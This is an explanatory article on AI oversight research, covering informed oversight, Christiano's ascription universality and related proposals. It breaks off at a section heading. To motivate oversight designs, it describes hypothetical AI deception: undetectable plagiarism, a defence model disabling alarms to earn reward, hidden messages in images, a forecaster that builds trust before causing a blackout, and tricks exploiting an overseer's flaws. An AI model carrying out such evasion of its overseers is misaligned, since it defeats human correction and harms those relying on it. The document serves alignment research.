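# Using a universal overseer to reverse-engineer and monitor another AI model

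## How a model can know what its overseer does not, 2016 to 2018

A universal overseer is a hypothetical system that knows everything a given AI model can reasonably be said to know, including knowledge that does not appear in the model's output. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the idea in 2019, and *Towards formalizing universality* defines such a system as better informed than any particular simpler computation. Engineers train and use AI models whose inner workings they cannot read, and anyone who wants to reward such a model for good actions, filter out bad ones or stop it altogether needs a way to judge what it does. The model being judged is called the target model, and the overseer that judges it can be people, other AI systems, or both together.

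The idea addressed a hard problem that Christiano had described in March 2016 and called informed oversight. The problem is how to judge an agent well when it knows things about its own action that the judge does not.

### Networks, rewards and amplification

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Units arranged in layers carry out these steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 4 and 1 gets the sum 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. The numbers that the units compute along the way are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training and hold, roughly, what the network has learned. The activations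 change with each input and hold, roughly, what the network is working out at the moment.

A training algorithm sets a model's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in many small steps. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the model produces an action, an overseer or a scoring program gives the action a number, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The number contains no instructions for earning a high score. If a bad action scores as well as a good one, the algorithm does not favour the good one. Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues (2016) listed this failure, reward hacking, among five practical research problems in AI safety, along with scalable supervision, the difficulty that arises when the real objective takes too many resources to evaluate often.

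An engineer can print out every weight and activation of a network, but the printout is millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Training rewards weights that work, whether or not a person could understand them. A single fact may be spread over thousands of activations, each of which may also play a part in many unrelated computations. The network may have learned regularities from its training data without ever representing them as sentences. Here, a model "knows" something if the information shapes what it does, whether or not anyone could find that information in the weights or activations.

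Christiano's interest in the problem came from a plan for training capable models under human supervision, described in the essays collected in *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018). The plan centres on an idealised process called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass subquestions to copies of the same process. Each copy is another person who may do the same, which creates a tree of people. For example, the person at the top could decide whether a long contract is fair by asking for a judgement on each clause, and no one in the tree would need to understand the whole contract. The person who gets clause 12 could ask what a technical term in it means.

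No one can hire enough people for a tree of that size, so iterated amplification approximates it. A person works with several copies of a weak model, which answer the subquestions, and this team is more capable than the model alone. Engineers then train a new model to imitate the team or to earn high scores from it. The new model replaces the old one as the person's assistant, and the cycle repeats. In every round, the overseer is a team that includes the previous model, and the hope is that this team remains more capable than the model it trains.

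In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related scheme called debate. Two AI systems receive the same question and defend opposite answers. They take turns making short statements, which may attack what the other has said. A judge, who may be much less capable than either system, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers need theory and experiments to determine which kinds of question a judge can settle correctly this way.

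### The informed oversight problem

Christiano's 2016 problem involves two agents. Agent A, the target model, produces an action. Agent B, the overseer, scores it, and training pushes A towards actions that score well. Christiano allowed B to be more capable than A, but that isn't enough, because A may come upon considerations while choosing its action that B never comes upon.

Let *y* be the action, U(*y*) its real value to the overseer and B(*y*) the score. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states that training on B(*y*) amounts to training on U(*y*) only if the score is an efficient estimate relative to A, meaning that A cannot use its information to predict the score's errors. Suppose A can write either of two novels. One is original and worth 1, and B would score it 0.8. The other is a disguised copy worth 0, and B would score it 0.9. Even if B's scores are excellent on average over all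 novels, training favours the copy, because A can tell which of the two B overrates.

Plagiarism was the main early example. B asks for a new novel, and A takes its plot and most of its scenes from an obscure book that B has never read. A needs only one book to copy from, but B would have to compare the novel with every book in existence to be sure that nothing was copied. B can therefore be the better reader and critic and still give a plagiarized novel a high score. B's best hope is to look at how A produced the text. If A fetched the book from a library while writing, a log of what it fetched would reveal the copying. If A saw the book during training and can reproduce it from its weights, there is no fetch to log, and B is left with only the weights, which it cannot read.

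Christiano later used an example with more at stake than whether an AI's novel is original. In it, the target model defends a computer system against attackers, and the owner gives a high reward whenever no attack appears to have taken place. The model can earn that reward by keeping attackers out or by disabling whatever would have alerted the owner to them. Even a recording of every bit that crosses the network would be almost useless to the owner, because a sequence of bits can look harmless and do great damage.

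In the plagiarism case, the overseer has not seen the relevant book. In the computer-defence case, the overseer has seen everything the target model has seen but lacks the understanding to interpret it. Better logging would help only in the plagiarism case. The target model got its understanding from training, which adjusted its weights over many episodes and kept whatever helped it predict and act. An overseer could search the same data for the same patterns, but this explicit study isn't guaranteed to find everything that training encoded in the weights.

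Money alone does not solve this problem, because paying for more scores does not help if each score misses the same fact. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the target model is still affordable if it scores fewer than one action in ten.

The overseer could guard against this by giving a low score to any action whose rationale it does not understand, but the rule is hard to apply because understanding is a matter of degree. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer will have foreseen some and missed others. Some actions also work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a model barred from taking them will lose out to models that can. The overseer could relax the rule and accept kinds of action that have worked before, but these may only have appeared to work. For example, a defence system that keeps the alarm from detecting threats will appear to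 work even when it fails to stop them.

Changing the training method does not close the gap either. An engineer could train the target model to imitate good work instead of earning a score. One standard way of doing this uses a second network to distinguish the model's output from genuine examples, but that network has as much difficulty detecting a copied picture as a human overseer does. Inferring a scoring function from examples of good behaviour still produces a scorer, which needs as much information as any other.

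Arbital gives simplified cases that show which part of this problem an honest explanation could fix. In one, A has to output part of a Sudoku grid that fits some full solution. A finds a full solution and outputs a piece of it. B can also solve Sudokus, but most of B's solutions do not match A's piece, so B cannot tell whether the piece is valid. A can fix this by showing the whole grid. In another case, B wants pictures of cats with no secret message in the pixels, but cannot detect such messages. A can prove that a message exists by pointing it out, but there is no short proof that a picture has none. The overseer therefore needs the target model to volunteer evidence against its own work, and needs a way to reward it for doing so.

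### Paying for explanations

Christiano had suggested training A to produce an explanation along with each action, and rewarding it for the sum of B's evaluation of the action and a measure of how informative the explanation is. These two terms conflict when an informative explanation would lower B's evaluation. For example, B might score a bad action 0.9 without an explanation and 0.2 after a full one. If a full explanation earns 0.3, A gets 0.5 for explaining and 0.9 for explaining nothing, so training favours withholding the explanation. Raising the reward for a full explanation to 1 brings the total for explaining to 1.2, but then the bad action also beats a good action that scores 0.8 and leaves little to explain. The model learns to choose actions for what it can reveal about them.

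In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders tried to separate the two incentives by having the overseer, B, use what it learned from earlier explanations. B scores each action before reading the explanation for it, and rewards an explanation only for new information. With the same figures, including 0.3 for an explanation, the bad action and the explanation that exposes it earn 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 the first time. The second time, B recognizes the trick, scores the action 0.2, and gives no reward for the repeated explanation. Because each action is a separate training episode, this later drop in reward doesn't discourage the model from explaining the trick. Over time, every trick the model can explain should stop earning a high score.

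Saunders acknowledged several weaknesses in the scheme. It rewards each type of explanation only once, which gives the training algorithm very little to learn from. The explanation has to teach B about a whole class of actions, since a confession that covers one plagiarised novel does not help B detect the next. A model may also be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it, and until it can, it is misaligned and nobody can tell. The scheme cannot catch deceptions that have no generalisable explanation. The first instance of every trick also does its full harm, which is tolerable for novels but much less so for a model that guards a computer network.

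### Penalties that grow as detection becomes unlikely

Saunders's other proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, does not require explanations. It borrows a principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. The overseer needs only a check that has some nonzero probability of catching a forbidden action. When the check catches one, the overseer imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

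Suppose a forbidden action gives the target model a reward of 1, and the overseer has a 1% chance of catching it. If the model keeps that reward even when caught, its expected reward is 1 − 0.01 × P, where P is the penalty. Cheating therefore loses reward on average once P exceeds 100, even though 99 cheats in 100 go unnoticed. If the overseer also cancels the gain, the threshold is 99. In the plagiarism case, the overseer can compare the submitted text with books drawn at random from the library. If the library has a million books and the overseer draws one, it has a one-in-a-million chance of catching a text copied from a single book, so the penalty has to be about a million times the gain.

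The penalty deters cheating only if the model takes it into account. Saunders assumes that the target model can correctly model the reward scheme and calculate the expected value. But a reinforcement learner acquires its dispositions from rewards it has received. If the chance of detection is 1%, it will be penalized about once in every hundred cheats and should learn early not to cheat. If the chance is one in a million, it could cheat several hundred thousand times, receiving a reward of 1 each time, before the first penalty.

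Huge penalties also distort the behaviour of a model that is trying to comply but isn't sure whether it has. Saunders imagines a model that must choose between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post, and that might accidentally repeat something it has not read. Suppose the Shakespeare essay would overlap with five books in the library and the other essay with one. With one random draw from a million books and a penalty of a million, the expected penalty is 5 for Shakespeare and 1 for the blog post, so the model avoids Shakespeare even if that essay is more valuable. It also comes to prefer actions whose faults, if they have any, are hard to find. Making each action's penalty inversely proportional to its chance of detection would fix this. Penalties of 200,000 for the Shakespeare essay and a million for the other would give an expected penalty of 1 in both cases.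 The overseer will seldom know those chances, so Saunders suggests using a lower bound on each, which preserves the deterrent but removes only some of the distortion.

The scheme fails if the overseer has no chance of detecting the deception, because zero times any penalty is zero. This happens when an overseer has no test for secret messages in cat pictures, or checks a novel against a library that lacks the copied book. Saunders needs a set of possible hints that always contains at least one that would expose the deception. He considers a very large set, such as every string of text up to some length, on the grounds that one of them must describe what the model did wrong. If the strings are 100 binary digits long and only one reveals the deception, the chance of detection is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the penalty has to be around 10³⁰. Some of the other strings might also persuade the overseer that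 a perfectly safe action is forbidden.

Christiano's more practical suggestion is to sample locations in a record of the target model's memory as it ran, because he expects a forbidden action to leave a trace somewhere. For a neural network, that means sampling activations, and the overseer would have to recognise the trace. Arbital likewise says that an overseer shown the target model's whole thought process must understand something about how that model thinks, and that a solution needing only weak assumptions about this would be better. Christiano did not claim to have such a solution. His call for criticism of iterated amplification, *Prize for probable problems*, includes informed oversight among the parts of the plan that might be impossible.

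## The 2019 definition of a universal overseer

Saunders's schemes work only if the overseer can recognise a forbidden action when given the right explanation or hint. A universal overseer would not need that help. *Towards formalizing universality* calls the defining property of such an overseer "ascription universality". Christiano chose this awkward name partly to signal that the definition was preliminary and partly to save simpler names for better definitions.

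Adam Shimi's *Universality Unwrapped* (2020), which explains the definition to other researchers, treats it as a first attempt to specify what it would take for one system to understand all the knowledge in another computation. Shimi considered this open problem more important than Christiano's formula. An overseer with that understanding could work out why a model's strategy succeeds and use the same strategy to match the model's performance. It would also notice if the model withheld information.

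### Finding out what each side believes

Christiano's definition compares the beliefs of an overseer, A, with those of a target computation, C. C can be a trained model, part of a model, or the process that trained the model. The lettering differs from that in his 2016 problem.

To find out what A believes, someone asks it questions, and A answers in the same fixed language, such as English with room for very long compound terms. If A is asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) and answers that there probably are, then that is A's belief. Christiano pointed out that this method would fail for someone who speaks only Spanish or who answers dishonestly. For an overseer, this makes the test stricter, because anything A knows but does not report does not count.

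The same method would be too lenient on C, because a deceptive model has plans that it does not report when asked. The definition therefore considers many ways of saying what a computation believes, which Christiano called ascriptions. The simplest is to take C's answers at face value, and a slightly more elaborate one is to look for beliefs about hidden facts that would explain those answers.

Another kind of ascription starts from C's choices. An observer can give a chess program a position, see which move it makes, and assume that it is trying to win. The move may make sense only if the program believes that Black wins a certain line of play. Over many positions, its moves may reveal a general belief, such as that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained over the opponent). An observer who instead assumed that the program was trying to play like a human would ascribe to it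 beliefs about what humans do.

Another kind is based on how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 when it receives the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then we can say the program knows that 113327 is prime. But 113327 is prime as a matter of mathematics, so it could not have been composite. Christiano was not sure that anyone could make this "would have" precise.

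An ascription can also cover just one part of a computation or apply under just one condition. A model that answers differently in English and in Spanish can have two sets of beliefs. A subroutine that arranges data in memory can have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. Engineers don't need to be able to carry out any of these ascriptions, because the ascriptions only define what the overseer must compete with.

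The definition counts every "reasonable" ascription. Christiano did not define the word, but his main test was that the hard work must not be done in making the ascription. Rohin Shah gave an example in the January 2020 issue of his Alignment Newsletter, which summarised alignment research. A program that always outputs "Yes" will answer correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The program does not know the theorem, because it would also say yes if asked whether the theorem is false. Anyone who credits the program with that knowledge is relying on their own knowledge of the answer.

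### The dominance condition

One set of beliefs can be better informed than another and still be less accurate about some quantities, because learning a true fact sometimes moves an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters both give rain a 30% chance. One of them looks outside, sees dark clouds and raises her estimate to 70%, but the day stays dry. She knew more than her colleague and was less accurate. A definition of "better informed" therefore can't require greater accuracy about every quantity, since no one could meet that standard.

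Christiano therefore defined the comparison from the point of view of an observer, who has to decide whether to trust the overseer. One set of beliefs epistemically dominates another, for this observer, if the following equation holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here 𝔼 stands for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's, and 𝔼² for those that some ascription assigns to C. A bounded quantity always lies between fixed limits. If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the expectation of X is the probability that the statement is true. Φ is information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given".

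The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, after learning Φ, expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. For example, if the observer learns only that the overseer's estimate is either 0.6 or 0.8, and considers these equally likely, the right side is 0.7. Under the equation, the observer's own estimate must also be 0.7.

"Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and open in the product topology. Each set of beliefs can be pictured as an infinite table with one number for every quantity. A statement about the tables is open if, whenever it is true, someone could confirm it by reading a finite number of entries to a finite number of decimal places. For example, "the overseer's estimate is between 0.89 and 0.91" is open, but "the overseer's estimate is exactly 0.9" is not, because a difference could always appear in a later decimal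 place.

This restriction matters because X may depend on the beliefs themselves. For example, suppose X is 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Any estimate the overseer gives will be off by at least one half, and an observer who knows the estimate exactly can do better. Christiano thought preventing such paradoxes would take at least some continuity requirement. He was not certain his equation was exactly the right one.

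### A worked example

Suppose C has designed a computer, and let X be 1 if the design contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. The overseer puts the chance of a backdoor at 90%. Under a reasonable ascription of beliefs, C puts it at 20%. The observer hears both numbers.

If the overseer dominates the model, the observer must conclude that the chance of a backdoor is 90%. The observer may not average the two estimates to get 55%, or even go down to 85% because the model's estimate was 20%. The overseer must already have taken into account any good reasons for the model's estimate.

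Dominance could fail even if the overseer is right on average. For example, the overseer might rate 2,000 designs at 90%, while the model's ascribed belief is 20% for half of them and 95% for the other half. Under dominance, the observer expects about 900 backdoors in each half. If the observer instead expects 850 in the first half and 950 in the second, the total is still 1,800, but dominance fails because the model's beliefs help to separate the safer designs from the more dangerous ones. The overseer's ratings therefore miss information reflected in the model's beliefs.

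One clean design would not show that dominance had failed, since the observer expects one in ten of these designs to be clean. Dominance can also hold when the model makes a guess that the overseer considers silly and turns out to be right. It fails only if the observer can tell in advance that the model's beliefs would improve on the overseer's.

The condition is hardest to meet when the model believes in a danger that the overseer has not found. Suppose a model makes a design and assigns a 95% chance that it contains a backdoor, while the overseer assigns 2%. Most people would side with the model. An observer could stay at 2% only if confident that the overseer would have known about any backdoor the model knew about.

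Φ can also be information about the overseer alone. The observer must still adopt the overseer's belief, so dominance includes trusting the overseer even when Φ contains nothing about C. A reader of the Alignment Newsletter asked in what sense this was trust "over" C. The answer was that Φ may contain information from C, and the observer must still trust the overseer. The condition doesn't cover information from anyone else, so if a security expert has examined the design and disagrees with the overseer, the observer can side with the expert.

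Dominance also depends on how a system arrives at its beliefs. Suppose two programs both output 90%, one after analysing the circuit and the other because a programmer typed in that number. An observer who knows this may trust only the first.

### An overseer that grows with the model

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considered a family of overseers, with an overseer A[C] for each computation C, in which more complex computations get more powerful overseers. A[C] epistemically dominates C if the beliefs it reports dominate C's beliefs under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

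Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He modelled this on the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how much simpler C had to be, he gave the example of an idealised HCH that can search perfectly for the best answers. He hoped that this HCH with a budget of *kn* would dominate the same HCH with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. If *k* were 2, an overseer with 2,000 units of computation could dominate a target with 1,000. If *k* had to grow with the size of the target, the overseer would soon need too much computation to be practical.

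The definition has two versions, which differ in what the overseer receives. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on the complexity of C, so the same overseer has to dominate every computation of that complexity without seeing any of them. For example, Christiano hoped that a debate with *n* rounds would dominate any fast computation with *n* − 1 rounds of alternation, which are roughly moves and countermoves.

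A universal overseer must compete with computations that specialise in very different things, which may seem impossible. Shah's example was the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. One program might reason about fixed-point theorems, another about neural networks, and a third about how democratic institutions will respond, and the overseer has to match whatever each of them justifiably concludes. The Alignment Newsletter explains that the idealised version makes this easier by assuming perfect optimisation. A perfect debater can find the most important consideration without spending any computation on the search, so the overseer only has to present it properly. Shah was not sure that even this would work, because the overseer has to state its beliefs in plain English, and C may hold the same beliefs in a very different form.

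Real systems cannot search perfectly, so in the practical version A[C] also receives C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the participants in a debate might see the training data and share weights and activations with the network while it trains. The overseer then has to understand only one computation, and it can use that computation's internals to do so.

Splitting the definition this way also divides the research problem into two questions. The first is whether a procedure such as debate would be universal if its participants could search perfectly. The second is whether access to a network's weights and activations can make up for their imperfect search. Christiano did not expect any practical procedure to be universal unless its idealised version was. He also thought that none of the practical procedures he listed was plausibly universal without some further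 mechanism, and he preferred to work on the idealised version first.

### Trust from one observer's point of view

The most obvious objection is that dominance is subjective. Dominance means that the observer believes the overseer is better informed than C, and the observer could be wrong.

Christiano replied that actual superiority on every question is unachievable and that the subjective condition is enough for his purpose. If C plans to trick an overseer that dominates it, the observer does not expect the plan to succeed. People work on AI safety because they have reason to expect something bad, and a technique that removes that reason has dealt with the problem that motivated the work. Something bad could still happen, so researchers should keep looking for other reasons to expect it.

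One commenter asked whether "does not expect" just meant a probability below one half. Christiano said he meant something much stronger. If C has a hidden aim that the overseer cannot detect, the existence of that aim gives the observer no evidence that harm is coming. For instance, if C proposes a computer with a working backdoor, the overseer will know about the backdoor. A search through a very large number of computations might still find one that fools the overseer by chance. Christiano answered by treating the whole search as C, so that the overseer must also dominate the search.

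This reply is convincing as long as the observer has good judgement. The observer must also keep trusting the overseer after learning any permitted information about the two sets of beliefs, so an overseer does not pass just because nobody has looked closely. But an observer who falls for bad arguments may trust an overseer that makes them. Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter that the definition does not rule out an overseer whose arguments are convincing but invalid. Other parts of Christiano's plan would have to prevent that.

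The subjective definition also covers models the observer does not understand, whenever their record gives the observer a reason to trust them. Otherwise the definition might seem too easy to satisfy, because the overseer could ignore the beliefs of any opaque model. Christiano's example is a computation that searches for a simple program that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs the program on a new image. The observer may have no idea how the program works but will still expect it to do well, because it did well on the training images. If the program in effect detects a curve that is typical of pictures of dogs, the overseer must know about the curve too.

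### Facts that only the observer knows

The equation has a side effect that Christiano acknowledged. The overseer has to know every fact that the observer knows.

A commenter gave the example of a random number from 1 to 10 that the observer has just thought of. If the number is 7, the observer's estimate is 7, whatever the overseer believes. The overseer can only guess, and its best estimate is 5.5. The two sides of the equation differ, so the overseer fails the definition, although the number has nothing to do with whether the overseer understands C.

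The commenter suggested changing the equation so that, once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, no further information about the two sets of beliefs should change the observer's estimate. This handles the random number, because the observer says 7 both before and after learning more. But Christiano replied with a case where the problem returns.

Suppose there are two hard questions, each with the answer 0 or 1. The overseer and C know both answers, and the observer knows neither. The observer has secretly picked one of the questions, and X is its answer. Suppose the first answer is 0, the second is 1, and the observer picked the second question. The overseer does not know which question the observer picked, so it estimates X at 0.5. After hearing this estimate, the observer also estimates X at 0.5. If the observer then learns that the overseer's answer to the second question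 is 1, the observer's estimate rises to 1. The overseer has failed the new test too, although it knows everything that C knows.

This requirement also makes universality depend on who is assessing it. Christiano might accept a debate as universal with himself as judge, but he could accept one judged by someone else only if he believed that person knew everything he knew. Engineers building a commercial product could conclude at most that they themselves believe their AI serves its users well, and users with different beliefs might disagree.

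The problem gets worse if the people inside HCH may see only short, safe inputs. Christiano wanted this restriction because arbitrary inputs could lead people to behave badly. But people working under it can't use everything they know, so the overseer will lack some of the observer's knowledge, and universality would have to be judged without that knowledge. A commenter objected that the sensible default is not to trust a point of view less informed than one's own.

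Christiano compared this to learning that you would expect an AI to have good outcomes if you knew little chemistry. He thought you should be fairly happy to hear this. The AI might cause a disaster that any chemist could foresee, but overall you should not expect a safety problem. He also agreed that nobody should have to rely on such a roundabout conclusion, and blamed the definition. A better definition would probably use justified belief and would not need an observer. Philosophers have studied justified belief extensively, and he saw no immediate way to improve on their results.

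*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers when a principal should let an AI agent make decisions. If the two share the same values and face the same problems, the principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only under "total trust", which means deferring completely to the agent's expectations. The paper calls this condition extremely demanding, but finds that handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational under much weaker conditions. Total trust differs from dominance because it involves no target computation, but the result suggests that an overseer could be useful for some questions long before it was universal.

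### Beliefs, behaviour and the word "reasonable"

Another commenter's objection was that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs, including C's, from its outputs without assumptions about how rational it is. The same problem affects attempts to deduce what a system wants. A chess program that moves its rook to a square where it will be captured may want to win and believe the rook is safe, or it may want to lose and know the rook will be captured. The move fits both explanations, so the person interpreting it has to choose which beliefs to attribute to the program.

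In answer to a related question, Christiano said that he did not assume any fact of the matter about what a system believes. The definition uses every reasonable ascription of beliefs to the system, and the overseer must dominate them all. It therefore has to do at least as well as a program that believes the rook is safe and as one that knows the rook will be captured. Applying the definition requires deciding which ascriptions are reasonable, though not which one is correct.

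Allowing silly ascriptions does no harm. For example, someone could ascribe to a program that adds numbers a belief about which sums please God. The program has done nothing to make this belief accurate, so the observer has no reason to prefer it to the overseer's view. More generally, Christiano argued that C becomes hard to dominate only when it does real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

Some ascriptions of knowledge are a problem because they involve reasoning that the program hasn't done. If we credited a program that stores the basic axioms of arithmetic with believing everything that follows from them, it would "know" the answers to problems that no mathematician has solved, and no overseer could match it. But if the definition excluded every ascription that required some interpretation, a model could hide its knowledge from the overseer by storing it in an unfamiliar form. The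 line between acceptable and unacceptable ascriptions has to fall between these extremes. Christiano called it the biggest source of informality in his definition, and used examples to show roughly where it lay.

The Alignment Newsletter adds an example that shows why the observer's trust also matters. One program prints that P equals NP, an open question in computer science, and another prints that it does not. Both programs are trivially simple, and one of them must be right. If the overseer had to match any program that was right, it would have to solve the problem just to match a program that prints a sentence. But the observer has no reason to trust either program, so the overseer can ignore both.

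### A deceptive search stored as a table

In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a case in which the overseer could examine a whole model and still miss a deception. He started with an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers. Its internal reasoning contains beliefs that it does not state, so an overseer that has to match every belief one could reasonably ascribe to the system must know about them.

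Suppose an engineer runs this system on every question it could receive, say 10,000 of them, and records the answers in a table, then deletes the system and uses the table instead. The table gives the same deceptive answers by lookup, without any plan or search for ways to deceive anyone. If an ascription may be based only on the reasoning inside the final system, it will reveal nothing hidden, and someone might conclude that the table is safe.

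A real AI model is not expected to be a giant table, but Hubinger was concerned that distillation could produce something similar. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of another. The first model or the training process could search for deceptive answers, and the new model could store only the results. The new model's behaviour would then be dangerous because of reasoning that happened before it existed.

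Christiano agreed that this was the right concern and said that his definition could handle it. In his reply to *Nuances with ascription universality*, he wrote that the table is easy to dominate because it does no reasoning, but that the process that produced it may be hard to dominate, and the overseer should be compared with that process. Shah likewise concluded in the Alignment Newsletter that the overseer must be universal with respect to the whole training process as well as the final model.

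The change makes the overseer's task much larger, because A[C] grows with C and training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Transparency research tries to make the inner workings of AI systems readable. Hubinger pointed out that even if researchers could read everything inside a finished model, they might be unable to guarantee that it was safe unless they could also read the process that trained it.

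## How a universal overseer would detect bad reasoning

Even if an overseer dominated a target model and the process that trained it, the overseer's owners would still need a way to use that knowledge to control what the model does. The overseer could score the model's actions during training, or it could examine the finished model and block its use. Christiano argued that universality would make both approaches work.

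### Rewarding the better action

Let U(*a*) be the true value of an action *a* to the people the model works for, on a scale with fixed limits. Nobody can observe U(*a*) directly, so the overseer gives a reward r(*a*) equal to its best estimate, 𝔼¹[U(*a*)]. Assume training has worked, so the model picks whichever action would get the higher reward.

The model now picks *a*₁ over *a*₂, which means that r(*a*₁) is greater than r(*a*₂). Call this information Φ. It counts as "nice" under Christiano's definition, so the observer can apply the dominance equation to the difference in value between the actions:

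𝔼[U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂)] | Φ] = 𝔼[r(*a*₁) − r(*a*₂) | Φ] > 0

Dominance lets the observer replace the true difference with the overseer's estimate of it, which is the difference between the two rewards. That difference is positive given Φ, so the observer should also expect *a*₁ to be the better action. This remains true if the observer learns more about what the model believes, since dominance also applies given that information.

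In the plagiarism example, the overseer scored an original novel 0.8 and a disguised copy 0.9. An observer who learns that the model believes the second novel is a copy will expect it to be worth about 0. If the overseer dominates the model, the observer must also expect the overseer's score to be about 0, so a score of 0.9 would show that the overseer does not dominate the model. Dominance meets Arbital's requirement for a score whose errors the agent cannot predict.

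The argument also covers the error that ordinary scoring introduces when we pick the highest-scoring design. Suppose a model produces 1,000 designs that are all worth 0.5, and a reviewer's scores contain random errors. The design with the highest score will probably be the one with the largest error in its favour, so it might score 0.9 despite being worth 0.5. With a dominating overseer, Φ can be the information that design 412 scored highest. The observer must still expect design 412 to be worth its score, so the overseer's score must already allow for the chance that the design came first because of an error.

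The conclusion only compares two actions, and both might be harmful, so the overseer can also score the option of doing nothing. If the model prefers an action to doing nothing, then by the same derivation the observer should expect that action to be an improvement.

### Rejecting a malicious model

Some AI systems use a standard planning program to search for the best action, rather than learning which actions to take directly from reward. One model predicts what each action would lead to, and a second component scores how good that result would be. The danger is that the predictive model may have a goal of its own.

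Suppose two models have made identical forecasts of a city's electricity demand for 1,000 days. One only predicts demand. The other selects its forecasts to cause a blackout, and has been accurate so far so that the city would come to rely on it. On day 1,001, the second model forecasts very low demand, and the planner shuts down a power station that the city needs. Checking the first 1,000 days of forecasts could not have revealed the difference between the models.

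An overseer that dominates the malicious model can tell the two apart before day 1,001. The malicious model uses its goal to decide what to forecast, so we can reasonably say it knows the goal. The overseer must therefore know the goal too, and can discard the model.

Christiano also suggested a defence that doesn't involve inspecting each model. A planner that weighs several predictive models needs a prior, which is the probability it gives each model before seeing any data. If a universal overseer supplies the prior, that prior should be at least as good as any that a malicious model is using. The malicious model should then predict somewhat worse than the whole collection and lose influence. For example, if it gives each day's actual outcome 1% less probability than the collection does, its weight after 1,000 days will be about 1/23,000 of its original value.

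Researchers disagree about how serious this threat is in theory. Christiano argued that even the universal distribution, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, is "malign". Some of those programs could contain agents that predict accurately in order to influence whoever uses the predictions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic recalls thinking that this was not really an attack, because if an ideal reasoner takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, people should too. The sceptic later moved partway towards Christiano's view. A trained model can raise the same worry without any simulations if it has a hidden goal and a good record.

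### Bad reasoning inside the overseer

The overseer may also reason badly. HCH, the idealised tree of people who pass one another subquestions, could contain something like 10¹⁰⁰ people. In a group of that size, ideas that spread easily would displace others, whether or not they were true or harmless. Christiano worried that this selection could produce a plan that nobody in the tree intended.

His remedy was for HCH to check its own work. A checker receives a transcript of the questions and answers behind a result, looks for the argument most likely to reveal a problem, and judges whether the transcript is acceptable in light of that argument. If it is not, HCH gives no answer. The checker is another HCH whose results go through the same check. A malicious computation running inside HCH knows why its attack should work, so a checker that is universal with respect to that computation will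 know this too.

The check runs three times and the majority decides. Suppose an HCH computation has a one-in-a-million chance of turning malicious, and that a checker needs 100 times the budget and so has 100 times the risk, or 1 in 10,000. A bad answer would get through only if at least two of the three checks failed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 33 million. If the checker needed 1,000 times the budget, the chance would be 3 in a million, which is higher than the original one-in-a-million risk.

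These figures assume that the checks fail independently. An input that reliably corrupts the people who read it could corrupt all three checks at once. In that case, Christiano hoped that the people themselves would still be trustworthy and only part of the computation would be malicious, so that a smaller HCH, too small for the attack to run on, could find that part.

### What a successful trick would need

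To trick its overseer, a model has to find a harmful action that the overseer will approve. Unless it is guessing, it needs a reason to expect both the harm and the approval. That reason is one of the model's beliefs, so a universal overseer must already have taken it into account.

This applies even when the trick depends on the overseer's own weaknesses. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagined a design that exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as overlooking certain consequences or confusing two quantities. Suppose an overseer estimates that a chip will give off 100 watts of heat, and the model has learned from a long record that such estimates are 20 watts too low. An observer who learns this will expect 120 watts. The overseer dominates the model only if it has noticed the same pattern and corrected its estimate.

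Christiano added that an overseer that knows about the pattern and keeps reasoning that way in some sense endorses it. Dominance also requires the observer to agree. An overseer that knew it was too optimistic about new technology but still approved every project would not meet this requirement.

The model could still gamble on something that neither it nor the overseer has good reason to believe. Suppose it proposes 1,000 actions, and the overseer correctly estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Dominance does not remove this risk, but the overseer can calculate it for the whole series, and its owners can tell it to judge the series instead of approving each action separately.

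### Reconstructing deductions

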